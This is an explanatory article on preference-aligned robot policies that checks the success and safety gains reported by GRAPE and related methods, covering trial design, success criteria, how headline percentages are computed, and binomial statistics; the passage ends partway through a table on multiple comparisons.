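# Evaluating reported success and safety gains from preference-aligned robot policies

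## What preference alignment does to a robot policy, and what the papers claim

Preference alignment fine-tunes a robot on comparisons. Given two attempts at the same task, training makes the robot more likely to act as it did in the better attempt and less likely to act as it did in the worse one. Chatbot developers had used comparisons between answers for some years before the method spread to robots. Since late 2024, a series of papers has reported that robots fine-tuned this way succeed more often, cope better with tasks that differ from their training, and collide with fewer things. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes all three claims and publishes results task by task, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

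### Policies that copy demonstrations

A *policy* is the part of a robot's software that turns sensor readings into the next movement. In a *vision-language-action (VLA) model*, the policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually build a VLA model on a vision-language model, a network that has already learned to relate pictures to text, in the hope that being able to recognise objects will help the robot handle them.

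VLA models differ in how they produce an action. OpenVLA, the seven-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned, emits actions as tokens, much as a chatbot emits pieces of words. *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model, with seven tokens per action to cover movement, rotation and the gripper. Its version plans eight actions ahead, so it emits 56 tokens at a time. A *diffusion policy* instead starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into a short sequence of future actions. Flow matching is closely related. The network learns which direction to push the random numbers at each moment so that they end up as a usable action. Either technique can serve as a whole policy or as the last stage of a VLA model.

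Training starts with demonstrations, in which an operator steers the robot through a task while the system records images and actions. *Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)* then adjusts the network to make the operator's action at each recorded moment more probable, given the image and instruction. The resulting network is the *base policy*, the starting point for preference alignment.

The recordings that a robot policy learns to copy normally contain only successes, so nothing in them marks a failure as something to avoid. Zhang and colleagues add that some demonstrators prioritize speed and others care, and the recordings are not labeled with these priorities. In one example from *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm that had learned from a varied group of operators often grabbed a bag of chips by squeezing its middle. The user wanted the chips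 whole and would have held the bag by its edges.

### From ranked attempts to a new policy

In one GRAPE test case, a robot arm must pick up a white box and place it in a black pot, with an obstacle between them. Suppose the base policy tries this five times from the same starting arrangement. The attempts will differ because the policy draws its actions from a probability distribution. Say the arm drops the box on the first attempt and stalls on the fourth. On the second and fifth, it gets the box into the pot but knocks the obstacle on the way. On the third, it goes around the obstacle and places the box in the pot.

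A person or a program then ranks the five attempts. If collisions matter, the third attempt comes first and the stalled or dropped ones come last. The developers pair a high-ranked attempt with a low-ranked one and fine-tune the policy on the pair. They can then run another round with attempts from the new policy. GRAPE pairs each of the top *m* attempts at a task with each of the bottom *m*, which gives *m*² pairs per task.

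The choice of ranking changes the result. If only delivery counts, attempts two, three and five are equally good and the policy has no reason to go round the obstacle. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the base policy failed at the box task, the version tuned for task completion delivered the box but hit the obstacle, and the version tuned for safety delivered it without a collision. This is a single illustrated case, so it demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it works.

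For the fine-tuning step most of these papers use *direct preference optimization (DPO)* or a variant of it. Older methods first trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings and then used reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high predicted reward. DPO dispenses with the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, state the loss for single robot actions. With the shorthand $\rho(a) = \pi_\theta(a|s)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)$, it reads

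$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\log \rho(a^w) - \log \rho(a^l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here *s* is the situation (the camera images plus the instruction), $a^w$ is the action from the better attempt (*w* for winning), and $a^l$ is the action from the worse one (*l* for losing). $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy under training assigns to action *a* in situation *s*, where $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference copy, usually the base policy, so the fraction $\rho(a)$ measures how much more likely an action has become since fine-tuning began. The developers choose the positive number $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes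 an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and action pairs.

At the first training step the policy and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the winning action and halves that of the losing one, with $\beta$ = 1, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes log 4, $\sigma$ returns 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

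GRAPE applies the formula to a whole attempt instead of a single action. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so each logarithm becomes a sum over all time steps. Training therefore gives every action in the better attempt the same upward push, including any clumsy ones.

Policies that use diffusion or flow matching do not readily give the probability of an action, so the formula needs a substitute. FlowPRO and *NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) both use the network's prediction error. If the error on the winning action has fallen relative to the reference, the action is treated as more likely.

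The loss also depends only on the gap between the two terms, so training can improve it while lowering the probability of both the good and the bad action, as long as the probability of the bad one falls faster. FlowPRO reports a test of this on a real two-armed robot packing cosmetics. After one round of fine-tuning, plain DPO succeeded in 13% of trials from starting positions inside the region the SFT data covered and 5% from positions outside it. FlowPRO's own loss, which adds a penalty for drifting from the reference and a term for copying the winning action, reached 94% and 91%. This is one task in one laboratory, but the difference is large, and it means that much of a gain credited to "preference alignment" may come from whatever was added to the preference term.

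### Who or what does the ranking

People are the natural judges of a robot's attempts, but they are slow. Wu and colleagues found that collecting 200 rankings for a single task took about a day. Their method, RAPL, therefore uses only 20 human rankings to adjust how the system represents images, then ranks further attempts automatically with a visual reward computed from that representation. People may also have no clear answer when asked which of two attempts is better if one is faster and the other gentler. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and compare attempts on each one separately. They use the answers to train a reward model, and then a policy that takes the desired scores as an input. This is preference learning, but it doesn't use the DPO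 loss.

A person can also express a preference by intervening. DPO needs two actions from the same situation, which is hard to arrange on real hardware because some mistakes, such as spilling a drink, can't be undone. FlowPRO addresses this by rewinding the arm to a moment before the mistake and showing the operator, in a headset, an image of the scene at that moment. The operator puts the objects back and demonstrates the right movement, which is then paired with the original mistake. HAPO, the method in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), doesn't use pairs. A person takes over when the robot gets into trouble. The corrections are labeled desirable and the ten steps before the takeover undesirable, and the training objective uses each labeled action individually.

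Much of the ranking is automatic. GRAPE combines three signals:

- a cost for each stage of the task, from functions that a language model writes after a vision-language model has split the task into stages;
- a success indicator, equal to 1 if the attempt completed the task and 0 if it did not;
- the policy's own log-probability of producing that attempt.

NORA-1.5 scores actions using a *world model*, a network that predicts a compressed version of what the camera would show after a given action. An action scores well if the prediction is close to an image of the goal. Because these predictions are noisy, Hung and colleagues add a second score, at half the weight, for closeness to the action in the original demonstration. In *NeurRAFT* (2026), the motion planner generates the candidates, and the method ranks them by clearance, the distance the arm keeps from obstacles.

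Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, use a stricter test. They state requirements for a simulated drone in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for conditions such as keeping a minimum distance from a table or returning to base before a deadline. A program then sorts recorded flights by whether they satisfy the formula. Chen and colleagues make their comparisons without any attempts by the robot. They draw the path of a demonstrated movement onto the camera image, then take the matching action as the winner and an action from an unrelated example as the loser.

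The way training examples are ranked affects the strength of the evidence, because the ranking may use a criterion similar to the one in the final test. Wang and colleagues sort their training flights by whether they satisfy a formula, and their main result is the share of test flights that satisfy a formula. GRAPE trains its safety version on rankings that weigh collision costs more heavily, then reports its collision rate. Training for an outcome and measuring it on fresh trials is legitimate, but the results can mislead if the ranking and the test both miss the same failure. For example, if a collision cost depends on a few tracked points and ignores the robot's elbow, fine-tuning could favour movements that swing the elbow into things, and a test that also ignores the elbow would record an improvement.

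An experiment in GRAPE gives some idea of how much each signal contributes. In Simpler-Env, a simulator of robot-arm tasks, the full ranking led to an average success rate of 43.11%. The rate fell to 34.36% without the success indicator, 36.83% without the cost functions, and 38.56% without the policy's own score. The success indicator, which coincides with the test metric, therefore contributed the most. But it was not enough by itself, since pairing random successes with random failures gave only 34.63%.

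### Three kinds of claim

Papers tend to make three kinds of claims, though they often group them under a single word such as "robustness" or "reliability". The first is that the policy succeeds more often on in-domain tasks, which are similar to those it trained on. The second is that it succeeds more often on unseen tasks, which differ from the training tasks in the object, scene, wording or action. The third is that it behaves more safely, which may mean fewer collisions, more clearance or obedience to a stated rule. A paper can establish one of these without the others. For example, the version of GRAPE that delivered the box but struck the obstacle improved on the base policy's in-domain success but not on its safety.

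The table gives each claim as its paper states it. GRAPE reports relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 50% counts as 25%, while Torne and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report percentage points, so the same rise counts as 10. RAPL's headline figure measures how much human feedback is needed, and its aim of handling objects as the user prefers is closest to the safety claims.

| Method | Authors | Platform | Type of gain | Claim as stated |
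|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE | Zhang and colleagues | Real robot arm; two simulators | Trained tasks, unseen tasks, safety | Success up 51.79% on in-domain and 58.20% on unseen tasks; collision rate down 37.44% |
| RAPL | Wu and colleagues | Three real tasks with diffusion policies; simulation | Behaviour closer to the user's preference | Alignment with five times less human preference data |
| HAPO | Xia and colleagues | Four simulated tasks; a real packing task | Trained tasks; unseen disturbances | Superior generalization and robustness |
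| NORA-1.5 | Hung and colleagues | Two simulators; a real robot arm | Mainly task success | Consistent improvement in simulation and on the real robot |
| FlowPRO | Wu and colleagues | Four real two-armed tasks | Trained tasks | Highest success rate on every task (92–99%) among five training methods |
| Freeform Preference Learning | Torne and colleagues | Four real and two simulated tasks | Task performance; steerable behaviour | 38 points better than sparse-reward and binary-preference methods |
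| Logic-VLA | Wang and colleagues | Simulated drone | Obedience to formal rules, including unseen ones | Rule satisfaction up 24.8 to 40.7 points; task success down by at most 1.8 points |

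## From single trials to a headline percentage

Every percentage in the table above started as a list of successes and failures. In one of GRAPE's robot tasks, an arm had to pick up corn and put it in a black bowl. The base policy succeeded in 2 of 10 trials and the aligned policy in 7 of 10. To produce a headline gain of 51.79%, researchers choose where the objects start, run the trials, decide which ones succeeded, average over tasks, and turn the difference between two averages into one number. A choice at any of these steps can change the result, sometimes by more than the reported gain.

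Much of the practical advice on these steps comes from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024). It proposes rules for testing policies on physical robots and illustrates them with surprises from the researchers' own tests.

### Where the objects start

Learned policies are very sensitive to how the scene looks at the start of a trial. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that fold a T-shirt, running each one five times from each of five starting arrangements. Policy A succeeded in 72% of its trials and policy B in 80%. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements. From the two harder ones, policy A succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and policy B in 5 of 10. If the team had tested one policy mostly on easy arrangements and the other mostly on hard ones, it could have reported a large advantage for whichever policy got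 the easy ones.

This can happen without anyone noticing. In another example, three policies for pushing a bowl had similar success rates, between 64% and 68%. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues plotted the bowl's position at the start of each trial, they found that the positions differed between policies. The similar rates are therefore weak evidence that the policies are equally good. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend matching the starting positions, either by marking the scene or by overlaying a saved image on the live camera view and adjusting the scene until the two line up. They also want papers to state how the test positions relate to those in the training data, since a policy may do well only near the positions it saw in demonstrations.

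Zhang and colleagues started the objects in exactly the same positions for every policy. Version 2 of their paper reports ten attempts at each of 30 tasks on a Franka robot arm, or 300 trials per policy. Four of the tasks are in-domain. The other 26 change the surroundings (eight tasks), the object (four), the action (seven) or the wording of the instruction (four), or require the robot to tell left from right (three).

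The paper doesn't make clear whether the ten attempts at a task began from ten arrangements or from one. Ten attempts from a single arrangement mostly measure how reliably the arm can repeat one movement. In such a test, Shirt policy A would have scored 100% from some arrangements and done badly from others.

The ten attempts at each task may not have been independent. In version 1, the base policy's number of successful grasps out of ten is even for 26 of the 28 tasks, whereas independent attempts would give an even number only about half the time. Attempts run in pairs from the same start, usually with the same outcome, would produce a pattern like this. But the pattern is weaker for the other policies, and Zhang and colleagues describe no such pairing, so it may have another cause.

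### Who runs the trials, and in what order

The rest of the room can change even when the objects are arranged the same way. Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested shirt policy A from four of the original arrangements after the laboratory was reorganized. The policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier trials from those arrangements, but it failed all eight new trials. Because the arrangements were the same, the team could tell that something else about the scene had probably changed.

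Suppose a laboratory tests its base policy one week and its aligned policy the next. If a camera or the lighting shifts in between, the effect of that shift can't be separated from the effect of the training. Evaluators usually avoid this problem by interleaving the trials. They run every policy from one arrangement, in random order, before setting up the next.

The evaluator, who sets out the objects, watches the robot and records the result, can also introduce error. An evaluator who knows which policy is the new method may unintentionally score close cases in its favor. In a *blind* test, the evaluator doesn't know which policy is running. Kress-Gazit and colleagues add that the people who recorded the demonstrations should not score the trials, because they know how to set up the scene so that the robot succeeds.

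Zhang and colleagues report neither blinding nor a random order. They also don't identify the scorer or state whether they tested all the policies on the same days. They probably didn't test OpenVLA-DPO on the same days as the others. This comparison policy appears in version 2 but not in version 1, which came out about three months earlier. The version 2 totals for the base policy and GRAPE exactly equal their version 1 totals plus the results of two new tasks, so the team evidently kept the earlier trials. Unless it had already tested OpenVLA-DPO and left it out of version 1, it ran that policy's trials well after those earlier ones.

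The reported improvement may still be real despite these gaps. The aligned policy succeeded in 151 of the 300 trials and the base policy in 97, so a biased scorer would have had to misjudge dozens of trials to create the whole difference. That seems unlikely when the scorer is usually judging whether a carrot is on a plate. A change in the room is harder to dismiss as a cause, because it can affect every trial in a session.

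Other laboratories have shown that blind, randomized comparisons are practical. The Toyota Research Institute used them in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which compares policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. Evaluators ran the trials in bundles. Every trial in a bundle began from the same arrangement, the order of policies was random, and the evaluator didn't know which policy was running. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on robot hands, reports that the Toyota team ran 50 robot trials for each combination of task, policy and test condition, and analysed close to 2,000 real trials from nine robot stations.

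*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) follows the same procedure on a two-armed robot to test whether a different choice of starting noise helps flow-matching policies. The paper notes that interleaving also spreads the effects of slow changes, such as robot wear or operator fatigue, about equally across the policies. Blinding and random ordering require no extra trials, so a small laboratory could adopt both.

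*RoboArena* (2025) addresses the problem of one laboratory testing its own method by using evaluators at seven academic institutions. They choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two policies without knowing which is which, and state which one did better. The organisers combine these judgements into a ranking. Based on more than 600 comparisons among seven policies, the ranking was closer to the result of exhaustive testing than the one from conventional tests at a single site.

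*RoboColosseum* (2026), a later proposal for large-scale robot testing, notes that RoboArena covers only one type of robot and that its open-ended design makes it hard to vary one factor at a time. Abuelsamen adds that RoboArena's organisers report neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. A ranking like RoboArena's could show that an aligned policy beats its base policy in many different rooms, which would be better evidence of generality than a test in one room. But it wouldn't show how many percentage points the success rate rose, and no paper in the table above has ranked its aligned policy this way.

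### What counts as success

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a trial in which a robot poured ice from a cup into a sink, then hesitated, put the cup down on the table and tipped it over. Of three of the paper's authors who watched, two called the trial a failure and one called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that evaluators need a written criterion before the first trial, detailed enough to settle such cases. "The robot poured the ice into the sink" isn't enough. A better criterion requires the robot to pick up the cup, pour out all the ice and put the cup back without tipping it. They want the designer of the behaviour to write the criterion and someone else to apply it, since a second person is more likely to notice what it leaves open.

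Criteria vary so much that success rates from different papers are rarely comparable. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands and found that 98 stated a criterion, no two of them the same. One paper counted a grasp as successful if the hand held the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required only half a second in simulation. A third scored each attempt under two sets of thresholds, and the choice between them could change the success rate by nearly 20 points, more than several of the gains in GRAPE's tables. Success is often harder to judge with multi-fingered hands than with a simple gripper, but the problem is not specific to hands.

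In GRAPE's robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues count a trial as a success if the object is "accurately placed" at its target, if the robot knocks over the right object, or if it presses the right button. They call these criteria strict, but the wording doesn't settle some cases. A grape might come to rest on the rim of the bowl, or the robot might press a wrong button before the right one. An arm that hits an obstacle on the way also appears to succeed as long as it delivers the object. Using the same loose criterion for every policy is fair in principle, but the scorer who decides the close cases may know which policy is running.

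A success rate alone also doesn't show how far the failed attempts got. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that flipped a pancake and served it on a plate in only 4 of 23 trials. It flipped the pancake in all 23 but nearly always failed at picking it up afterwards. They therefore have the evaluator answer a few yes-or-no questions during each trial, such as whether each arm picked up its spatula and whether the robot collided with anything. The Toyota evaluators answered similar questions.

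In a model report on picking up an energy bar and placing it on a tray, one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 blind trials and another in 14 of 20. The rates are almost identical, but the policies failed differently. The first failed mostly because it didn't hold on to the bar, while the second picked it up every time but sometimes took it to the wrong place. The report states the success criterion in one sentence and adds that collisions with other items didn't count as failures.

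Zhang and colleagues report one intermediate measure, the number of trials in which the robot grasped the object or, for buttons and knock-down tasks, approached and handled it correctly. The base policy reached this stage in 145 of 300 trials and the aligned policy, GRAPE, in 188. Of those trials, the base policy completed 67% and GRAPE 80%. Both counts are useful because a policy can do better on one and worse on the other. On the four tasks with reworded instructions, GRAPE grasped the object less often than the base policy (22 times against 26) but completed the task slightly more often (20 against 18).

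### Averaging over tasks

In version 1, Zhang and colleagues run ten trials on each of 28 robot tasks, sort the tasks into seven groups, and average the seven group averages. This gives 33.3% for the base policy and 52.3% for GRAPE, a gain of 19.0 points. Averaging by group gives a task in a group of three more weight than one in a group of five. Weighting all 280 trials equally would have given a gain of 18.2 points.

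Version 2 adds two towel-folding tasks and counts all 300 trials equally, which gives totals of 32.3% and 50.3%, a gain of 18.0 points. The old method would have given a gain of 19.2 points, so the change lowered the reported gain only slightly on this robot. The choice of method would matter more if GRAPE had helped greatly in a small group and not at all in a large one.

An average can also rest on very few tasks. GRAPE's in-domain gain on the robot comes from four tasks, in which successes rose from 18 to 27 out of 40. Five of the nine extra successes came from the corn task. The improvement is much more even across all 28 tasks in version 1, where GRAPE did better than the base policy on 22, equally well on three and worse on three. This evenness counts in GRAPE's favour, but the headline percentages don't show it. A statistical test is needed to judge whether counts of this size could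 arise by chance.

### Turning a difference into a headline

GRAPE raised the success rate on the robot's in-domain tasks from 45% to 67.5%, a gain of 22.5 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. Zhang and colleagues call this a "22.5% improvement" in the body of version 1 but give it as 50% in the abstract. Version 2 still mixes percentage points with relative gains. It describes a rise over another policy's 50% success rate as a "17.5% improvement", which is in points, and gives the overall gain in Simpler-Env as 46.10%, which is relative.

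The table shows the success rates behind GRAPE's two headline figures and both kinds of gain, calculated from the published results. The "new surroundings" row for the robot combines two groups of tasks.

| Platform | Tasks | Base policy | GRAPE | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler-Env | In-domain | 28.0% | 43.0% | 15.0 | 53.6% |
| Simpler-Env | New objects | 32.7% | 40.7% | 8.0 | 24.5% |
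| Simpler-Env | New sizes and shapes | 29.5% | 41.8% | 12.3 | 41.5% |
| Simpler-Env | New wording | 28.0% | 47.0% | 19.0 | 67.9% |
| Robot | In-domain | 45.0% | 67.5% | 22.5 | 50.0% |
| Robot | New surroundings | 35.0% | 55.0% | 20.0 | 57.1% |
| Robot | New objects | 25.0% | 52.5% | 27.5 | 110.0% |
| Robot | New actions | 24.3% | 35.7% | 11.4 | 47.1% |
| Robot | New wording | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5.0 | 11.1% |
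| Robot | Left and right | 20.0% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 133.3% |

The in-domain headline is the average of the two in-domain relative gains:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{43-28}{28}+\frac{67.5-45}{45}\right)=\frac{53.57\%+50.00\%}{2}=51.79\%$$

The 51.79% figure is the equally weighted average of GRAPE's improvement in a simulator and its improvement on a robot, so no policy improved by that amount on any set of tasks. A rounding error in the Simpler-Env averages also makes the figure slightly too low. The four tasks actually average 27.5% and 42.5%, which would make the headline figure 52.27%.

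Omitting LIBERO, a second simulated benchmark, matters more. Zhang and colleagues classify all their LIBERO tasks as in-domain, and version 1 reports an average gain on them of only 2.7 percentage points over the base policy. Even if the base policy had succeeded in just half of its LIBERO trials, that would be a relative gain of 5.4%. Averaging this with the other two relative gains would lower the in-domain headline from 51.79% to about 36%.

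The headline figure for unseen tasks takes more work to reconstruct. The three relative gains for unseen tasks in Simpler-Env average 44.62%, and the five for the robot average 71.73%. The mean of these two averages is 58.18%, close enough to the published 58.20% that Zhang and colleagues probably used a very similar calculation.

Averaging relative gains gives the most weight to the task groups where the base policy was weakest. On the three left-and-right tasks, the base policy succeeded in 6 of 30 trials and GRAPE in 14, a relative gain of 133.3%. That gain supplies more than a third of the robot average, although the group holds only three of the 26 unseen tasks. Weighting every task equally gives a relative gain of 57.0% on unseen robot tasks, where successes rise from 79 to 124 of 260 trials, and 44.4% in Simpler-Env. The midpoint is 50.7%. The same trials therefore support a headline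 of 58% or 51%, depending on whether one divides before or after averaging across tasks. Success on unseen tasks rises by 17.3 percentage points on the robot and 13.2 in the simulator.

GRAPE's in-domain gains are 15 and 22.5 percentage points, smaller than the 38 points that Torne and colleagues claim for Freeform Preference Learning, even though GRAPE's headline figure is 51.79%. The two papers use different tasks and comparison policies, so even the point gains don't show which method is better.

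Some of GRAPE's headline figures changed between versions while the underlying success rates stayed nearly the same.

| | Version 1 (November 2024) | Version 2 (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain gain in the abstract | 51.79% | 51.79% |
| Unseen gain in the abstract | 60.36% | 58.20% |
| Reduction in collision rate in the abstract | 44.31% | 37.44% |
| Robot trials per policy | 280 | 300 |
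| Robot success, base policy to GRAPE | 33.3% to 52.3% | 32.3% to 50.3% |
| Stated gain over the base policy in Simpler-Env | 13.57% (points) | 46.10% (relative) |

The Simpler-Env row shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In version 1, the average success rate rises from 29.54% to 43.11%, and Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as 13.57%. In version 2, the table is almost the same, but they describe the improvement as 46.10%. Dividing 13.57 by 29.54 gives 45.9%, so the second figure is essentially the same gain expressed relative to the 29.54% baseline. A reader who saw only the text of the two versions could conclude that the method had become more than three times as effective.

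The fall in the unseen figure is harder to explain. The method that reproduces version 2's 58.20% gives 56.8% when applied to version 1's tables, not the 60.36% in version 1's abstract. The two towel-folding tasks can't explain the fall. GRAPE succeeded in 5 of those 20 trials and the base policy in 2, so including them lowers both policies' success rates but raises the relative gain for new actions from 33.3% to 47.1%. Zhang and colleagues may have used a different formula in version 1, or corrected a mistake. The collision figure, which comes from separate measurements, fell further, by nearly seven points.

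Readers can find such discrepancies only because Zhang and colleagues published their results task by task. GRAPE meets one of the four reporting requirements that Kress-Gazit and colleagues propose by giving the number of trials in each condition. It partly meets two others, a clear criterion for success and a description of the starting conditions, but doesn't report the timing of the tests. Abuelsamen found that 19 of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments in his survey omit the number of trials. The clearest headline for GRAPE would have been the counts. On the robot, successes rose from 18 to 27 of 40 trials on in-domain tasks and from 79 to 124 of 260 on unseen ones.

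## What a small number of robot trials can show

GRAPE succeeded in 27 of its 40 in-domain trials, compared with 18 successes for the base policy. If GRAPE repeated those trials, it probably wouldn't succeed in exactly 27 again, because small shifts in an object's position and randomness in the policy's actions change the outcome of individual trials. Some of the gap between the two policies may therefore be luck.

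The standard way to judge this treats each trial as the toss of a weighted coin. The policy has a true success rate *p*, and every trial succeeds with that probability regardless of the others. The chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* trials then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Even if the trials are independent, a policy that succeeds half the time in the long run will succeed at least seven times in 17% of ten-trial tests. Real robot trials are often not independent, which usually increases the uncertainty.

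### The range around a success rate

A confidence interval turns a count into a range of plausible true rates. The *Wilson interval* contains every rate *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical random deviation in a sample of that size. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which scores each method on ten trials per task, uses this interval. For *k* successes in *n* trials, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

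$$\frac{k+\tfrac{1}{2}z^2\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\tfrac{k(n-k)}{n}+\tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n+z^2}$$

The paper's table of all possible scores out of ten shows that two successes are compatible with a true rate from 6% to 51%, and seven with a rate from 40% to 89%. On the corn task, GRAPE's base policy scored two and its aligned policy scored seven. Even ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

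An *exact interval* is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, without the approximation behind Wilson's formula. It includes every true success rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one, and a result at least as low, would each occur at least 2.5% of the time. This guarantees at least the stated confidence but makes the interval wider than Wilson's, so seven successes in ten trials give a range of 35% to 93%. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), notes that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of only 83.2%.

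The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. Near a success rate of 50%, it is about 30 percentage points either way with ten trials and about 10 with 100, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark. *RoboLab* runs ten trials per task, so it compares policies only on their combined scores. It advises running at least 100 trials per task to support claims about single tasks.

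### Comparing two policies

The intervals for two success rates can overlap slightly even when the difference between the rates is too large for chance to explain. Overlap therefore doesn't settle whether the rates differ, which is a separate question from how precisely each is known.

*Fisher's exact test* compares the two policies directly. In the corn task, one policy succeeded in two of its ten trials and the other in seven. If the policies were equally good, distributing those nine successes at random over the 20 trials would produce a split at least this lopsided 7.0% of the time. This percentage is the *p-value*. Researchers conventionally call a difference *statistically significant* if its p-value is below 5%, so a jump from 20% to 70% on ten trials each doesn't qualify.

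A simpler *z-test* divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error. Its approximation can make it too lenient with small samples, while Fisher's test tends to be too strict. The table shows the results of both tests on GRAPE's robot counts. Zhang and colleagues trained the comparison policy, OpenVLA-DPO, with preferences between single steps instead of whole attempts. The intervals for the gain combine the two policies' Wilson intervals.

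| Tasks | Compared with | Successes | Gain in points (95% interval) | Fisher | z-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in-domain | Base policy | 18 → 27 of 40 | 22.5 (1 to 41) | 0.071 | 0.043 |
| 4 in-domain | OpenVLA-DPO | 20 → 27 of 40 | 17.5 (−4 to 37) | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| All 30 | Base policy | 97 → 151 of 300 | 18.0 (10 to 26) | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| All 30 | OpenVLA-DPO | 118 → 151 of 300 | 11.0 (3 to 19) | 0.009 | 0.007 |

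GRAPE's in-domain gain over the base policy is borderline. It is significant at the 0.05 level on one common test but not on Fisher's, where one more success for GRAPE would have lowered the p-value to 0.041. The interval matters more than which side of 0.05 the result falls on, because the true gain could be negligible or nearly twice the reported one. The in-domain trials don't establish any gain over OpenVLA-DPO.

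The totals over all 30 tasks are much stronger evidence. If the trials are independent, chance alone would rarely produce a lead as large as GRAPE's over the base policy or OpenVLA-DPO. The same holds for the 26 unseen tasks alone, where Fisher's test gives p = 0.00008 against the base policy and about 0.03 against OpenVLA-DPO. The gap between OpenVLA-DPO and the base policy, 118 successes against 97, is not significant (p = 0.09).

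A Bayesian analysis gives a probability about the policies, unlike a p-value, which people often misread as the probability that the two policies are equally good. The analysis needs a starting assumption. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a common one, that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the test. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the success rate then has a Beta(*s*+1, *n*−*s*+1) distribution.

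Kress-Gazit and colleagues use the same assumption to compare two pancake-flipping policies, which succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 trials. They find an 11% chance that the policy with the lower score is actually better. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.26 for the same counts, so the two methods can leave different impressions of one result. For GRAPE's in-domain tasks, the Bayesian chance that the base policy is actually better is about 2%. That seems more reassuring than the p-value of 0.071, but it is based on the same 80 trials and a starting assumption that large gains and large losses are equally likely.

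### How many trials a gain requires

A test can also miss a real improvement. Its *power* is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For true success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ with mean $\bar p$, the number of trials needed per policy at the 5% level is

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

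This calculation gives 356 trials per policy to tell a 60% success rate from 70%, the same figure that Gao and colleagues report. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, so telling 60% from 80% takes only 82 per policy, while telling 60% from 65% takes nearly 1,500. Laboratories can often run only a small number of robot trials per setting, and *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 60 as an example. Tests of that size can detect only large improvements.

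If the true success rates in GRAPE's in-domain comparison were exactly the observed 45% and 67.5%, the z-test would detect the gain about 53% of the time with 40 trials per policy. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 76 trials per policy.

With 18 successes for the base policy, GRAPE needed 28 to pass Fisher's test, a gain of 25 points. If the true gain were 15 points, the comparison could pass only when luck inflated the observed gain. When tests have low power, publishing mainly the comparisons that pass will therefore overstate the gains, even if every laboratory reports its counts honestly.

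Laboratories can learn more from the same number of trials by matching them, so that both policies attempt each starting arrangement. The evaluator can then set aside the pairs where both succeed or both fail. *McNemar's test* checks whether one policy succeeds in significantly more than half of the remaining pairs. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs can be enough to detect a 20-point gap in success rates, which agrees with the standard formula if the policies' outcomes differ in 30% of the pairs. Without matching, distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 60% one takes 97 trials per policy.

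Zhang and colleagues used the same starting positions for every policy, but they published totals for each task, not the outcome of each pair of trials. For the borderline in-domain result, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.004 if GRAPE succeeded from every arrangement where the base policy did, plus nine more, and 0.11 if the two policies disagreed as often as the task totals allow. A list of the 40 paired outcomes would show where in that range the p-value lies.

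### Seven groups of tasks

The more kinds of generalization a paper tests, the more likely it is that at least one result will be significant by chance. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, this probability is 30% if the new policy is no better on any of them. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

| GRAPE's task group | Base policy | GRAPE | Gain in points | Fisher | After correction |
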